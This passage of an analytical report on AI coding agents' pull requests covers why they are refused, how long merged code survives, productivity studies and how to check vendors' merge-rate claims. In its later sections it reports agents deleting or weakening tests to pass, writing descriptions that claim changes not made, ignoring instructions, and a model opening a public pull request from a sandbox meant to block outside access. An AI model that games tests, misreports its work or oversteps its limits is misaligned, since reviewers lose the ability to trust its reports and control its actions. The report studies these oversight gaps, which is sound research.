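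The same study found no stated reason for 67.9% of the refusals, about twice the share in the other study. The shares probably differ mainly because this study looked for reasons in the review discussion, while the other also counted failing tests as a reason. People's pull requests were closed without explanation nearly as often as agents', at 62.4% compared with 69.0%.

When reviewers gave a reason, it was often that the project had chosen another solution. This accounted for 9.2% of agents' refused pull requests and 15.6% of people's. In both groups, reviewers said that a change introduced bugs or broke compatibility in only about 1% of refusals. Some reasons came up only for agents, including excessive size and distrust of AI-generated code. Distrust was the stated reason in one of the 545 agent cases, though more maintainers may have felt it without saying so.

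Two larger studies seem to disagree about the main cause of refusal. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues (2026) studied about 33,000 agent pull requests and pointed to abandonment by reviewers, duplicates and failing builds. According to Farrag, a study by Hindi and colleagues found that the dominant cause was code that didn't work properly. But Hindi and colleagues looked only at the minority of refused pull requests that had review comments. Reviewers have more to write about when code is wrong than when they have lost interest, so leaving out pull requests without comments overstates how often faulty code is the cause.

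Each reason says something different about the code:

| Reason for closing | Evidence about the code |
|---|---|
| It doesn't do what it should | Strong |
| The build or tests fail | Usually strong, unless they were already failing or unreliable |
| Poor design | Fairly strong, but it depends on the project's standards |
| Too large to review | Weak about correctness, but a real problem with how the agent delivered the work |
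| Another solution was chosen | Weak, since the other version may just have come first |
| The project doesn't want the change | Weak, since it mostly reflects the choice of task |
| Nobody responded | Unclear, since the reviewer may have been busy or unimpressed |
| Experiment or trial run | None |

The research team that examined the 353 refusals also read 364 merged pull requests. In 79.1%, they found no revisions in response to feedback and no commits from a reviewer before the merge. Reviewers asked the agent for revisions in 7.7% and added their own commits in another 7.7%. One or the other happened in 29 of Copilot's 49 merges, compared with one of Codex's 167. In this sample, reviewers usually helped shape Copilot's code before merging it but almost always accepted Codex's as submitted, though someone may have worked on the Codex code before opening the pull request.

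### Security-related changes

Maintainers have more reason to be careful with code that handles passwords, permissions or known vulnerabilities. Siddiq and colleagues found 1,293 security-related pull requests in AIDev-Pop, about 4% of the total, and confirmed each one by hand. The merge rates below cover only settled pull requests.

| Author | Security-related | Other work | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
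| Agents | 61.5% | 77.3% | 15.8 points |
| People | 79.2% | 83.5% | 4.3 points |

Agents' security-related pull requests also stayed open for a median of 3.9 hours, compared with about seven minutes for their other pull requests. They received an average of 2.5 review comments instead of 1.0. Siddiq and colleagues conclude that reviewers examine agents' security work especially closely. They calculate that the drop in merge rate is 3.7 times as large for agents as for people.

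Most of that drop seems to come from which agents do the security work:

| Agent | Merge rate, security-related | Merge rate, other work | Share of security-related pull requests (calculated here) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 49.6% | 55.5% | 38% |
| Devin | 52.1% | 55.8% | 28% |
| Codex | 86.6% | 85.8% | 22% |
| Cursor | 76.5% | 74.5% | 6% |
| Claude Code | 58.6% | 73.6% | 5% |

Codex wrote about two-thirds of the non-security pull requests but only 22% of the security-related ones. Copilot and Devin, which have low merge rates on both kinds, wrote most of the rest. If each agent's share of the non-security pull requests matched its share of the security-related ones, the non-security merge rate would be about 64% and the gap between the two rates would shrink to roughly 4 points (calculated here). The gap for people is about the same, so there is little sign here of a special penalty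 for agents. Claude Code is a possible exception, with a gap of 15 points, but it had only about 67 security-related pull requests.

Siddiq and colleagues tested another explanation, the length of the pull request's description. Among pull requests with descriptions of up to 69 words, maintainers merged security-related and other work at nearly the same rate. Among those with longer descriptions, they merged 53.4% of security-related pull requests and 60.2% of others. Siddiq and colleagues use length as a measure of the size of a change, but length also depends on the agent. The median description of a security-related pull request had 42 words for Codex, 336 for Copilot and 421 for Claude Code. Grouping pull requests by description length therefore also partly groups them by agent.

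The merge rate also varied with the kind of security work. It was 70.1% for configuration and compliance changes but 53.9% for vulnerability fixes. A refused fix may leave the project exposed, or someone may have already fixed the problem another way, and the merge rate doesn't distinguish between these cases.

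## What happens to the code after the merge

After merging a change, a project may undo it the next day, fix a bug in it a week later or rewrite most of it within a month. AIDev records the merge but not these later events, which are in each project's commit history. Li and colleagues ask, as an open question, which agent pull requests reach production and stay there without a revert or an urgent fix. To answer it, researchers have to download the projects' histories and trace the merged code through them.

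### Reverts, fixes, survival and churn

A revert is a commit that undoes an earlier one. Git's revert command writes a standard commit message, so a script can count reverts by searching for that message. The search misses code that someone removed by hand.

A follow-up fix is a later pull request that corrects a mistake in the merged one. Finding these takes judgement, because two pull requests can change the same file for unrelated reasons.

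Survival is the share of merged lines that are still unchanged after a given time. Git's blame command shows which commit last changed each line. Run in reverse, it shows the last version in which a line still existed. Churn is the portion of the code that people or agents soon rewrite or delete, and researchers may count it in lines or whole files.

Suppose an agent's pull request adds 100 lines across four files. In the week after the merge, a developer fixes a bug by changing 10 of those lines and deleting 5, all in one file. Another developer adds a feature to a second file without touching the agent's lines.

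| Measure after one week | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Line survival | 85 unchanged lines ÷ 100 added lines | 85% |
| Line churn | 15 changed or deleted lines ÷ 100 added lines | 15% |
| File churn | 2 files edited again ÷ 4 files | 50% |
| Follow-up fixes | One later change corrected a bug | 1 |
| Reverts | Nobody undid the pull request | 0 |

Churn is 15% or 50%, depending on the unit of measurement. Half of the file churn comes from developers who were simply building on the agent's work.

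### Does agents' code last as long as people's?

Popescu and colleagues found that agents' code was slightly less stable than people's. They sampled merged pull requests from their summer 2025 dataset, taking 1,560 commits each for Codex, Claude Code, Copilot, Jules, Devin and people. They took the agent's first real code change in each pull request and checked whether later commits changed the added lines within three days, one week and three weeks.

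Nearly half of the human commits still had all their added lines after three days. Every agent had a lower share in all three periods, but the differences were small (Cliff's delta between −0.05 and −0.14). Cliff's delta is the chance that a random agent commit survives better than a random human one, minus the chance that it survives worse.

Churn was also higher for agents. Most human commits had churn rates between 0 and 0.4, while Claude Code's were concentrated between 0.8 and 1. The rates barely rose between three days and three weeks, so most of the rework seems to happen early. However, the churn rate also counts new lines in the same files, so a high rate may partly reflect a fast-growing project.

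Requiring every line to survive also puts large changes at a disadvantage. If each line had a 99% chance of surviving, all the lines would survive in 55% of 60-line commits but only 2% of 376-line commits (calculated here). Those are roughly the median sizes of human and Claude Code pull requests in the dataset, counting both added and deleted lines. Size can't explain the result for Codex, whose pull requests were no larger than people's. Survival is also measured from the agent's first commit, before any review, so some lines may have been lost to corrections that reviewers asked for before the merge.

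Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, came to a different conclusion by comparing agents and people within the same projects. They followed every line that 1,470 agent and 1,332 human pull requests from AIDev added to 215 established projects, from the merge until the end of 2025. Their main analysis leaves out third-party and automatically generated code and gives every pull request the same weight:

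| Author | Lines changed or deleted within 14 days | By the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 9.6% | 34.5% |
| Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code | 8.3% | 24.1% |
| Devin | 12.0% | 38.0% |

A hazard ratio summarises the difference by comparing how likely agent and human lines are to be changed at any given moment, if they have survived until then. A ratio of 1 means no difference. For all agents together it was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.93), so agents' lines lasted longer. Devin's ratio of 0.95 wasn't significantly different from 1.

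The difference between agents and people depends on giving every pull request equal weight. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab show the effect of weighting with an imaginary project in which one pull request adds 10,000 lines that someone soon reformats, while 99 others add ten lines each that nobody touches. The share of code that changed is 91% if every line counts equally, but 1% if every pull request does. When they weighted every line equally in the real data, the difference between agents and people was no longer significant.

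Third-party code can distort the comparison even more. About 34% of the human lines but fewer than 4% of the agents' lines were in folders for copied or generated code, which projects often replace all at once. When every line counted equally, including those folders raised the share of changed human lines from 30.1% to 50.3%.

The same three researchers tested how much such choices matter in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), which runs 88 versions of the analysis. For the four agents other than Devin, a group made up mostly of Copilot, almost every version gave a hazard ratio below 1, though often not significantly so. Devin's result was much less stable. Across projects, its code changed sooner than people's in 15 of 22 versions when the analysis treated every line as independent, but in only 3 when it allowed for lines from the same repository changing together.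 That is no more than the researchers found after shuffling the labels at random.

They also reran the designs of five published studies on their own data, and changing a single choice changed the result each time. The published studies disagree too. For example, according to Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, Xia and Miller found that lines written by agents and by people changed or disappeared at a similar rate in 182 repositories.

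In established projects, there is little evidence that maintainers merge agents' code and soon remove it. It is less certain that this code lasts longer than people's. The evidence for this covers only pull requests opened by 1 August 2025, in projects with at least two contributors and at least one release or version tag. Most agent pull requests go to much smaller projects.

People also wrote some of the surviving code. *Will It Survive?* audited 325 agent pull requests and found that both the agent and a person had made substantial changes in 21.8% of them, and that only people had done so in 6.2%.

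Survival also does not show that code is good. Nobody edits the code in an abandoned project, and a bug can survive because nobody has noticed it.

### Fixes and bugs

In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) searched for follow-up fixes in projects with at least 500 stars. A pull request was a candidate if it was labelled as a bug fix, was merged within 30 days of the original pull request, and changed at least one of the same files, excluding files that change constantly, such as changelogs. Two people judged a sample of the candidates, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the rest. In a later check, 90% of the fixes the model accepted were real.

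Of 4,505 agent pull requests, 22.9% had a candidate fix, meaning a later fix to the same file, but only 4.5% had a confirmed one. Counting every candidate would have overstated the problem about fivefold.

Over the same period, 3.68% of agent pull requests and 2.34% of human ones had a confirmed fix. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent pull requests, with an interval from 1.10 to 2.39. The difference is large in relative terms but small in absolute terms, and it is based on only 74 agent and 95 human pull requests with a fix. Half of the fixes came within a week.

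Of the confirmed fixes to agents' code, the agent that wrote the original code opened 69.6% and people opened 27.4%. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues conclude that agents largely finish their own work, but their search probably missed many fixes by people because it covered only the pull requests in AIDev, which has just 6,618 human ones from 818 repositories. By comparison, in 489 Python projects, Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found more than 200,000 pull requests not attributed to the five agents, though over a longer period. Any human fixes the search missed would make the agents' share look too high, and could also exaggerate the gap in fix rates, because people open most of the fixes to human code.

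Other studies find that people maintain most of the agents' code. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab found that people made most of the later changes to that code by every counting method they tried. They also cite a study by Sawada and colleagues in which people did about 83% of the maintenance on files that agents created.

Later changes to merged code may be new features or improvements rather than repairs. In *Will It Survive?*, bug fixes made up 35.6% of the commits that changed agents' code and 32.5% of those that changed people's code. New features and improvements made up slightly more, at 38.3% for agents' code and 35.4% for people's.

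Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with the same number of human ones and checked which were later found to have introduced a bug. The agents' pull requests introduced bugs at a similar or lower rate, and most of the differences weren't statistically significant. This doesn't directly contradict the higher fix rate for agents, because the two studies cover different projects and identify problems differently. Together, the studies make a large difference in bug rates look unlikely, at least for bugs that somebody found.

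Some faults stay in the code for a long time, and the faulty lines then count as successes in a survival rate. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a study by Liu and colleagues in which automatic code scanners found problems that agents had introduced, and 22.7% of those problems were still in the latest version of the projects.

### Greptile's figures for re-edits and reverts

Greptile's *Agent leaderboard* (2026) has newer figures, from April 2026. It defines file churn as the share of files in a pull request that someone edited again within seven days.

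| Author | Files edited again within a week | Reverts per 1,000 merged pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 5.7% | 1.19 |
| Claude Code | 8.1% | 1.80 |
| Cursor's background agents | 8.8% | 3.41 |
| People | 10.0% | 2.72 |
| Devin | 13.5% | 3.50 |

Greptile sells AI code review, so it has a commercial interest in how people see the quality of agents' code. Its data probably come mostly from its customers, who may catch more problems before merging than other teams do.

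Re-editing a file can be a healthy part of development, such as when a team builds a feature in several steps. File churn can't distinguish this from repair work because it counts any edit to the file, even one that leaves the agent's lines unchanged. In *Will It Survive?*, later commits had touched 88.2% of the files in human pull requests by the end of 2025 but changed only 34.5% of the added lines.

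Reverts are clearer evidence of a problem, but they are rare. Devin had about 39 reverts and Cursor about 25, so either agent's rate could be above the human rate by chance (calculated here). The rates for Codex and Claude Code are far enough below the human rate that chance is unlikely to explain the difference, although these agents may have had easier tasks or more cautious users.

Greptile compares AI-assisted and human pull requests from the same developers, which reduces the effect of differences between developers. The AI-assisted pull requests had a 12% higher revert rate for changes to a single file and a 28% lower rate for changes to more than ten files. Developers still chose which tasks to give to AI, and they may have written the riskiest large changes themselves.

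### Tests

Good tests make code easier to change later because they can show when a change breaks something. Amplifying reports that in May and early June 2026, 40.8% of merged Codex pull requests touched test files, compared with 35.8% for Cursor, 28.3% for Copilot, 19.2% for Devin and 17.5% for Jules.

These figures don't measure test coverage, which is the share of a program's code that runs during its tests. A pull request that touches a test file may add a thorough test or delete one that was failing. Some changes, such as corrections to documentation, don't need tests. To measure the effect on coverage, researchers would have to run each project's tests before and after the merge.

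Greptile's AI reviewer flagged missing tests 2.37 times as often per line in pull requests from Cursor's background agents as in those from people. The other three agents were close to the human rate, from 0.93 times for Devin to 1.13 times for Codex. These figures depend on the AI reviewer's judgment of what needed a test.

### Do more merges mean more finished software?

Three studies from 2026 look at whether AI coding tools lead to more finished work as well as more pull requests. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) mainly uses public GitHub activity. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard use work records from more than 700 software companies. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses one company's internal records.

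| Study | Data | Pull requests | Later outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | Over 100,000 GitHub developers | 2.5 times as many | 30% more releases |
| Chen and Stratton | Over 700 companies | 23% more | No significant change in completed tasks |
| He and colleagues | 802 developers at one company | About twice as many | Revert rates and later fixes flat |

Demirer and colleagues combined the public data with Microsoft's records of tool use. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. Developers who had adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside them and agents that work alone wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. The increase was smaller at each later stage, with 2.8 times as many commits, 2.5 times as many pull requests and 1.3 times as many releases (versions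 packaged for users).

They explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous one with human work, such as review. If AI multiplies a stage's output by *A* and people do the same amount of work as before, the next stage's output grows by a factor of:

(*θA*^*ρ* + 1 − *θ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1) ÷ *σ*

*θ* (theta) measures how much the next stage depends on the previous one's output. The elasticity of substitution, *σ* (sigma), measures how easily extra output from the previous stage can replace human work. Demirer and colleagues estimate *σ* at 0.25, so code is a poor substitute for review. If *θ* is assumed to be 0.5, this report calculates that twice as much code would raise the next stage's output by 21%, and ten times as much would raise it by 26%, which is about the limit for any amount of code.

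They also checked four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. New apps had become more common since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't increased in any of them. The data don't cover most internal business software, and releases are an imperfect measure of finished work because many websites and online services go live without a release.

Chen and Stratton's data cover company work that isn't on public GitHub. According to UA.News' *Study*, a news article based on Ars Technica's coverage, merge requests (another name for pull requests) rose by 23% and lines of code by 30% after companies introduced AI agents. The rate at which companies completed tasks and larger product features didn't change significantly, and neither did the size or complexity of those tasks.

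Review seems to be part of the explanation. The average time from submission to merge rose by 49%, and the share of merge requests in which reviewers asked for changes nearly doubled. Some of the extra merge requests may also have been for useful work that nobody had listed as a task. Jellyfish, which supplied the data, said of an earlier version of the study that code quality didn't seem to be suffering.

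In June 2025, the chief technology officer of the company that He and colleagues studied set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company met it in the tenth month, by which time it was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. Counting only merged pull requests instead of all those opened barely changed the estimated effect of AI, so the increase didn't come only from rejected work.

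The extra pull requests were larger than before and included more features and bug fixes, so developers hadn't reached the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Revert rates and fixes after the merge stayed flat, but at the same revert rate, twice as many merges means twice as many reverts. The number of pull requests per reviewer also doubled, and people increasingly approved them without comment, so some problems may have gone unnoticed. The study doesn't show whether customers got twice as much useful software.

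None of the three studies can attribute its results solely to pull requests that autonomous agents wrote. Demirer and colleagues come closest, estimating that adding agents that work alone raised the increase in commits from 140% to 180%. But developers chose when to adopt these agents, and some may have done so just as they started a busy project.

In Chen and Stratton's data, agents were responsible for only 10.8% of merge requests. Their share would have had to be about 19% of the new total (calculated here) to account for the whole 23% increase, so much of the rise probably came from people who used AI while writing code themselves.

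He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after their first use of Cursor or Claude Code, whether or not the tool worked autonomously. Output rose by about 12% at first and kept growing with use. They consider this strong evidence that AI increased the number of pull requests, but not of exactly how much, because developers chose how heavily to use it.

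## What a merge cannot show about how the agent worked

Merge decisions, reverts, fixes and survival rates all concern the code, not how the agent produced it. Suppose two agents submit the same ten-line bug fix. Both read three files and ran the tests, but one also copied customer records from a live database to try out its fix, although the developer had told it not to. A reviewer would see identical changes, and a merge rate would count both as successes.

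### What the pull request leaves out

A reviewer normally sees the code change, the agent's description of it, the results of the project's automatic tests, and any comments. Much of the agent's work leaves no trace there:

| Part of the agent's work | Does the pull request show it? |
|---|---|
| Commands it ran | Only if the description mentions them |
| Systems and data it reached | Rarely, unless they left a trace in the code |
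| Attempts it discarded | Only those it had already saved to the branch |
| Instructions it ignored | Only if the reviewer knows the instructions and the breach affected the code |

The session log records what an agent read, ran and changed, so it contains most of what a merge cannot show about how the agent worked. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) covers 635,886 sessions from 40,565 public repositories, nearly all from Copilot's cloud agent. The average session had 45.6 actions, such as opening a file or running a command. About 17 of those involved the command line (calculated here), where an agent can do far more than edit code.

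Submitted code sometimes shows that an agent ignored an instruction. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (2026) looked at requests for log statements, which are lines of code that record what a program does as it runs. Only 1.3% of the pull requests came with such a request, and agents failed to comply 67% of the time. A reviewer who has seen the request can check for the missing lines. But if an agent contacts an outside service after being told not to, the code it submits may not show it.

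An instruction can also forbid the pull request itself. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) disclosed that an internal model, told to post its results only to Slack, had opened a pull request on a public GitHub repository. Nobody could have told from the code alone that the model wasn't supposed to submit it.

### Who can read the session logs

Copilot's cloud agent is the most open of the main products. By default, anyone with access to a repository can read the agent's sessions there, according to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*, so sessions on public repositories are open to everyone. Users can archive sessions but not delete them. Since March 2026, every commit by the agent has also carried a permanent link to its session log, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). Claude and Codex can run on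 the same platform, but together they account for only about 1% of the runs that Richards and colleagues collected.

When Copilot runs on a developer's own machine, its log is private unless the developer shares it, and the developer can delete it. Logs from local Claude Code, Codex and Cursor sessions are also generally private unless the developer publishes them. *SWE-chat* (2026) gathered almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had installed a recording tool and agreed to make the results public. These developers may work more carefully than most, or at least worry less about what their logs reveal.

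AIDev has no session logs for any agent, so the many papers based on it can compare a pull request's description with its code, but not with what the agent did.

It isn't clear how often reviewers open the logs available to them. AgentLogs records what agents did, but not who looked at the logs. Most agent pull requests have no recorded human review, so regular log reading is probably rare. The logs are also long, and GitHub's website shows them only in abridged form. *Knowledge-Based Pull Requests* (2026) argues against simply attaching the full log to a pull request, because it may contain passwords and conclusions that the agent later dropped, and because it would just give reviewers a different pile of text to read.

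An agent's own messages are shorter but cover much less. The 5,851 recorded sessions in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) contain 355,942 actions and 41,622 replies to the user, or about 8.6 actions per reply (calculated here).

In *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent's log helps reviewers find faults in its code. They had coding agents produce 339 solutions to 113 tasks, then used a language model to compare each solution with a reference version and list the solution's problems. The lists contained 882 problems in total. AI reviewers found an average of 23.0% of these from the code alone and 25.9% with the full log, which helped in only four of the six set-ups. Reviewers did better with just the agent's messages (29.0%) or with a map that linked points in the log to the evidence for them (30.4%).

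An agent's log can help a reviewer decide what to test, even if it doesn't prove that there is a bug. In one case, an agent adding a feature to cattrs, a Python library that converts data from one form to another, wrote in its log that developers' custom conversion rules would still work. The AI reviewer read this and tested the feature with a rule that should always return 999, but the feature returned 1.

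The gain from the full log is small, and human reviewers might benefit more or less than AI ones. Several members of the research team work at Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells the agent with the most open logs. The experiment counted only problems in the code, so it didn't test whether a reviewer with the log would notice that an agent had done something it wasn't allowed to do.

### Descriptions that don't match the code

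Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, searched 23,247 settled pull requests from AIDev-Pop for descriptions that don't fit the change. They gave each one a score between 0 and 1:

Score = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

The first part compares the length of the description with the size of the change. The second checks whether the kinds of files the description mentions, such as tests, were changed. The third checks whether the description's wording suits the type of task. Gong and colleagues counted a score below 0.61 as a serious mismatch and found 406 such mismatches, or 1.7%.

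| Agent | Pull requests | Serious mismatches | Mismatched ones merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 2,675 | 8.7% | 3.4% |
| Cursor | 682 | 4.5% | 67.7% |
| Claude Code | 220 | 0.9% | 1 of 2 |
| Codex | 16,779 | 0.8% | 62.5% |
| Devin | 2,891 | 0.4% | 5 of 11 |

The 1.7% figure is rough and probably too low. In a sample of 600 pull requests that two people checked by hand, about a quarter of those the score flagged weren't serious mismatches, and the score missed nearly half of the serious mismatches.

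Gong and colleagues also sorted 432 pull requests with partial or serious mismatches by type. In 45.4%, the description claimed changes that the agent hadn't made. In another 22.0%, it left out significant changes. Omissions are arguably worse for reviewers, who have less reason to look for changes that the description doesn't mention.

Across all five agents, maintainers merged 28.3% of the pull requests with seriously mismatched descriptions and 80.0% of the others. Most of this gap comes from Copilot, so it isn't strong evidence that reviewers catch the mismatches. Copilot's agent opens a draft before doing the work, and some of its mismatches are probably abandoned drafts with a plan and little or no code. For the other four agents, maintainers merged 62% of the mismatched pull requests and about 83% of the rest (calculated here), though the code in the mismatched ones may have been fine.

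A merge rate can't show whether claims about how the agent worked are true. If a pull request's description includes a claim that the agent ran the full test suite three times, the code is the same whether or not the agent did so.

### Tests that agents weaken or delete

Passing tests are often the main evidence that a change works, but the agent can edit the tests in the same pull request. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier reports of agents that got past failing tests by deleting them or changing the expected answer. To see how agents treat tests in real projects, the paper compares 18,375 merged pull requests with agent involvement and 95,759 with no detected agent, all from the same 391 Java repositories.

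Agents deleted tests less often than people did. Within the same repository and for changes of the same size, an agent's pull request had 23% to 49% lower odds of deleting a test, depending on how the test related to the rest of the change. It also had lower odds of modifying an existing test. When agents modified a test, they removed or rewrote at least one check about as often as people did (14.0% of cases versus 13.9%).

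The most worrying edit leaves a test with no checks of its own, so that it passes as long as the code doesn't crash. This happened to 458 of the tests that agents modified (0.79%) and 1,658 of those that people modified (0.49%). Most of the cases came from a few projects, and some may be harmless because a developer can move a check into a shared helper function. Milanese and colleagues conclude that they can't tell from their data whether agents weaken tests more than people do. The study included only merged pull requests, so it also can't show how many bad edits reviewers rejected.

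The new tests an agent writes can be weak. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) examined 86,156 changes to test files in AIDev-Pop and found that 80.2% added no explicit checks or only weak ones, such as checking that a result exists without checking its value. That figure overstates the problem because a file that an agent modified may already have contained good checks. Among newly created test files, the share with strong checks ranged from 18% for Codex to 67% for Claude Code.

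Milanese and colleagues found a much better result for agents. Only 6.4% of the tests agents added had no explicit check, compared with 10.6% of the tests people added. The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because Banik and colleagues also count weak checks against the agent, look only at the lines it added, and include rejected pull requests in many languages.

Merge rates don't necessarily rise with better tests either. In the AIDev data, 59.7% of pull requests with the strongest checks were merged, compared with 72.6% of those with weak or missing checks. But the pull requests with the strongest checks also tended to be larger and come from more popular projects. After adjusting for size, project popularity, agent, language and type of task, Banik and colleagues found that the strongest checks were associated with 28% higher odds of a merge.

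Passing tests can be uninformative even when the agent hasn't touched them. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), a study of 4,882 pull requests from AIDev, the projects' existing tests ran 61.5% of the lines that agents had changed in Java but only 27.0% in Python. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, they ran none of the changed lines. Those tests would have passed whatever the agent had written there, unless it broke something elsewhere.

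### A hypothetical example with Bayes' rule

Suppose that 5% of an agent's pull requests involved an unauthorised step, such as reading data that the developer had put off limits. These numbers are invented, because none of the studies above measures how often this happens. Bayes' rule gives the share of merged pull requests that involved such a step:

Share among merged = (*u* × *a*) ÷ (*u* × *a* + (1 − *u*) × *b*)

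Here *u* is the share of all pull requests with an unauthorised step, *a* is the chance that maintainers merge one of those, and *b* is the chance that they merge any other. With 1,000 pull requests, 50 have an unauthorised step and 950 don't:

| Chance of merging with the step (*a*) | Chance without it (*b*) | Merged | Share of merged work with the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 40 + 760 = 800 | 5.0% |
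| 90% | 80% | 45 + 760 = 805 | 5.6% |
| 40% | 80% | 20 + 760 = 780 | 2.6% |

In the first row, reviewers can't see the unauthorised step, so the share of pull requests involving one stays at 5% after merging, however carefully reviewers read the code. In the second row, the step helps the agent write better code, perhaps because the agent saw in the forbidden data what the right output looked like. Unauthorised steps are then slightly more common in merged work than among all 1,000 pull requests, and the agent's merge rate rises from 80% to 80.5%. Merging filters them out only in the third row, which requires something about the step to put reviewers off.

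Pull requests whose descriptions don't match their code are a real example of the third row, since a reviewer can compare the two. They made up 1.7% of the pull requests that Gong and colleagues studied but only 0.6% of the merged ones (calculated here).

### When checking the code is enough

Reviewers have never watched their human colleagues work, and they don't ask which web pages someone read or how many bad versions they deleted. There may be even less reason to ask when an agent works in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. Copilot's cloud agent gets a new sandbox for every session, which GitHub describes as temporary. If the agent can affect the project only through its pull request, a strange command or a failed experiment disappears with the sandbox. A reviewer who checks the code change properly has then checked nearly everything that matters to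 the project, so reading 45 actions to approve a ten-line fix would be a poor use of their time.

This is a good argument when the sandbox blocks outside access, contains no passwords or private data, and lets the agent write only to its own branch. Somebody also has to read the whole change, including edits to tests and to the settings that control automatic checks. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) adds that independent validation may require tests the agent can't alter, or a person who looks at the code instead of the agent's summary.

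The argument fails when something important happens before the merge. *When Agents Act Unwatched* gives three examples: tests that contacted an outside service, a command that exposed a secret, and an agent that changed a shared branch. Refusing the pull request wouldn't undo any of these. OpenAI's model reached GitHub from a sandbox designed to block external access. OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work.

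The argument is also much weaker for an agent that runs on a developer's own machine, where it may be able to use the developer's files, passwords and connections to company systems. Claude Code began as that kind of tool, and it opens more public pull requests than any other agent.

If an agent works in a perfect sandbox, reviewers can decide whether to accept its code change by looking at the change alone. But a company might also treat a high merge rate as a reason to give the agent access to its live systems. It would then need to know whether the agent stays within its instructions when it has the chance not to, and a merge rate from inside a sandbox is almost no evidence of that.

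## Checking a merge rate quoted by a company

Companies usually quote a merge rate as a single percentage and omit most details of the calculation. A customer choosing an agent, or a journalist deciding whether to repeat the claim, can still learn a lot by comparing the number with public data. The procedure below works for claims from a small vendor that ranks itself against its rivals and from GitHub, whose 2026 figures show agents' pull requests overtaking everyone else's.

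### What to establish before using the number

1. Find the original statement and save a dated copy. News articles tend to drop conditions such as "within two weeks", and a live leaderboard can change overnight.
2. Work out which pull requests the rate covers. They might come from all of GitHub, from public projects only, or from the company's own customers.
3. Look for the rule that decides whether an agent wrote a pull request. A vendor with its own usage records may count more accurately than any public search, but nobody outside the company can repeat the count.
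4. Find the denominator. If the company publishes counts as well as a percentage, divide one by the other and see whether the result matches.
5. Check the dates and the deadline for merging. An agent's rate from last summer may describe a model that the vendor has since replaced.
6. Look at the baseline. "More often than human developers" means little if the people worked in stricter projects.
7. Find out who merged the code. A rate made up mostly of self-merges shows that users kept what they had asked for, not that a second person approved it.
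8. Consider what the publisher gains. A commercial interest doesn't make a number wrong, but it suggests which missing details to look for first.

Few companies answer all eight questions. When an answer is missing, it helps to estimate how much it could change the rate. Leaving out drafts might shift the rate by a few percentage points for one agent and by 20 for another, so an omission that barely affects one claim can invalidate another.

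LinearB's short definition of its 30-day acceptance rate specifies the denominator, the deadline and the kind of agent, but not who merged the pull requests. It covers agents that take a high-level task and carry out the whole process, and gives Devin and Copilot's coding agent as examples.

### Tembo ranks its rivals and itself

Tembo sells background coding agents to technical teams. Its *AI Coding Agents Leaderboard* compares its own agent with better-known ones by merge rate. On 14 August 2025, Devin was first with 93%, followed by Codex with 88%, Tembo with 72%, Copilot with 61% and Cursor with 58%.

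Tembo published the counts along with the rates, and they show that the denominator is the total number of pull requests. But the leaderboard gives no detection rule, and its description of the data, pull requests "across GitHub", leaves unclear whether private repositories are included.

Here are Tembo's figures for its four rivals next to two public sources from the same year:

| Agent | Tembo, 14 August | LogicStar, all public projects, merged ÷ settled | AIDev-Pop, first version, merged ÷ all opened |
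|---|---|---|---|
| Devin | 93% | 74.1% | 48.9% |
| Codex | 88% | 93.4% | 65.3% |
| Copilot | 61% | 77.4% | 38.2% |
| Cursor | 58% | 83.7% | 51.4% |

Three of Tembo's rates look reasonable. Dividing LogicStar's merges by all opened pull requests gives 62.5% for Copilot and 55.0% for Cursor, each within about three points of Tembo's figure. Tembo's 88% for Codex is plausible because Codex's rate over all opened pull requests should be somewhat below LogicStar's 93.4%.

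Devin's 93% merge rate is 44 points above its rate in AIDev-Pop. The order of the agents also differs, because Devin ranks first in Tembo's table but has the lowest of the four rates in LogicStar's.

The formula can't explain the gap between the Tembo and AIDev-Pop merge rates, because both divide by all opened pull requests. Even if the few pull requests Devin still had open had all been merged, its AIDev-Pop rate would have risen only to 51.6%.

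The choice of projects explains part of the gap, because AIDev-Pop covers only popular ones. That could account for most of the rise from about 50% to 74%, but another 19 points remain unexplained. The remainder is at least that large, because LogicStar leaves out open pull requests and Tembo's formula would give Devin a lower rate on the same data.

Devin may also have improved, since its merge rate was rising in 2025 and AIDev's first version ends in June of that year. But LogicStar's data run from May to about mid-October, which includes the weeks around Tembo's figure. Improvement would explain that figure only if August was an exceptionally good month or Tembo used a short period in which Devin did unusually well.

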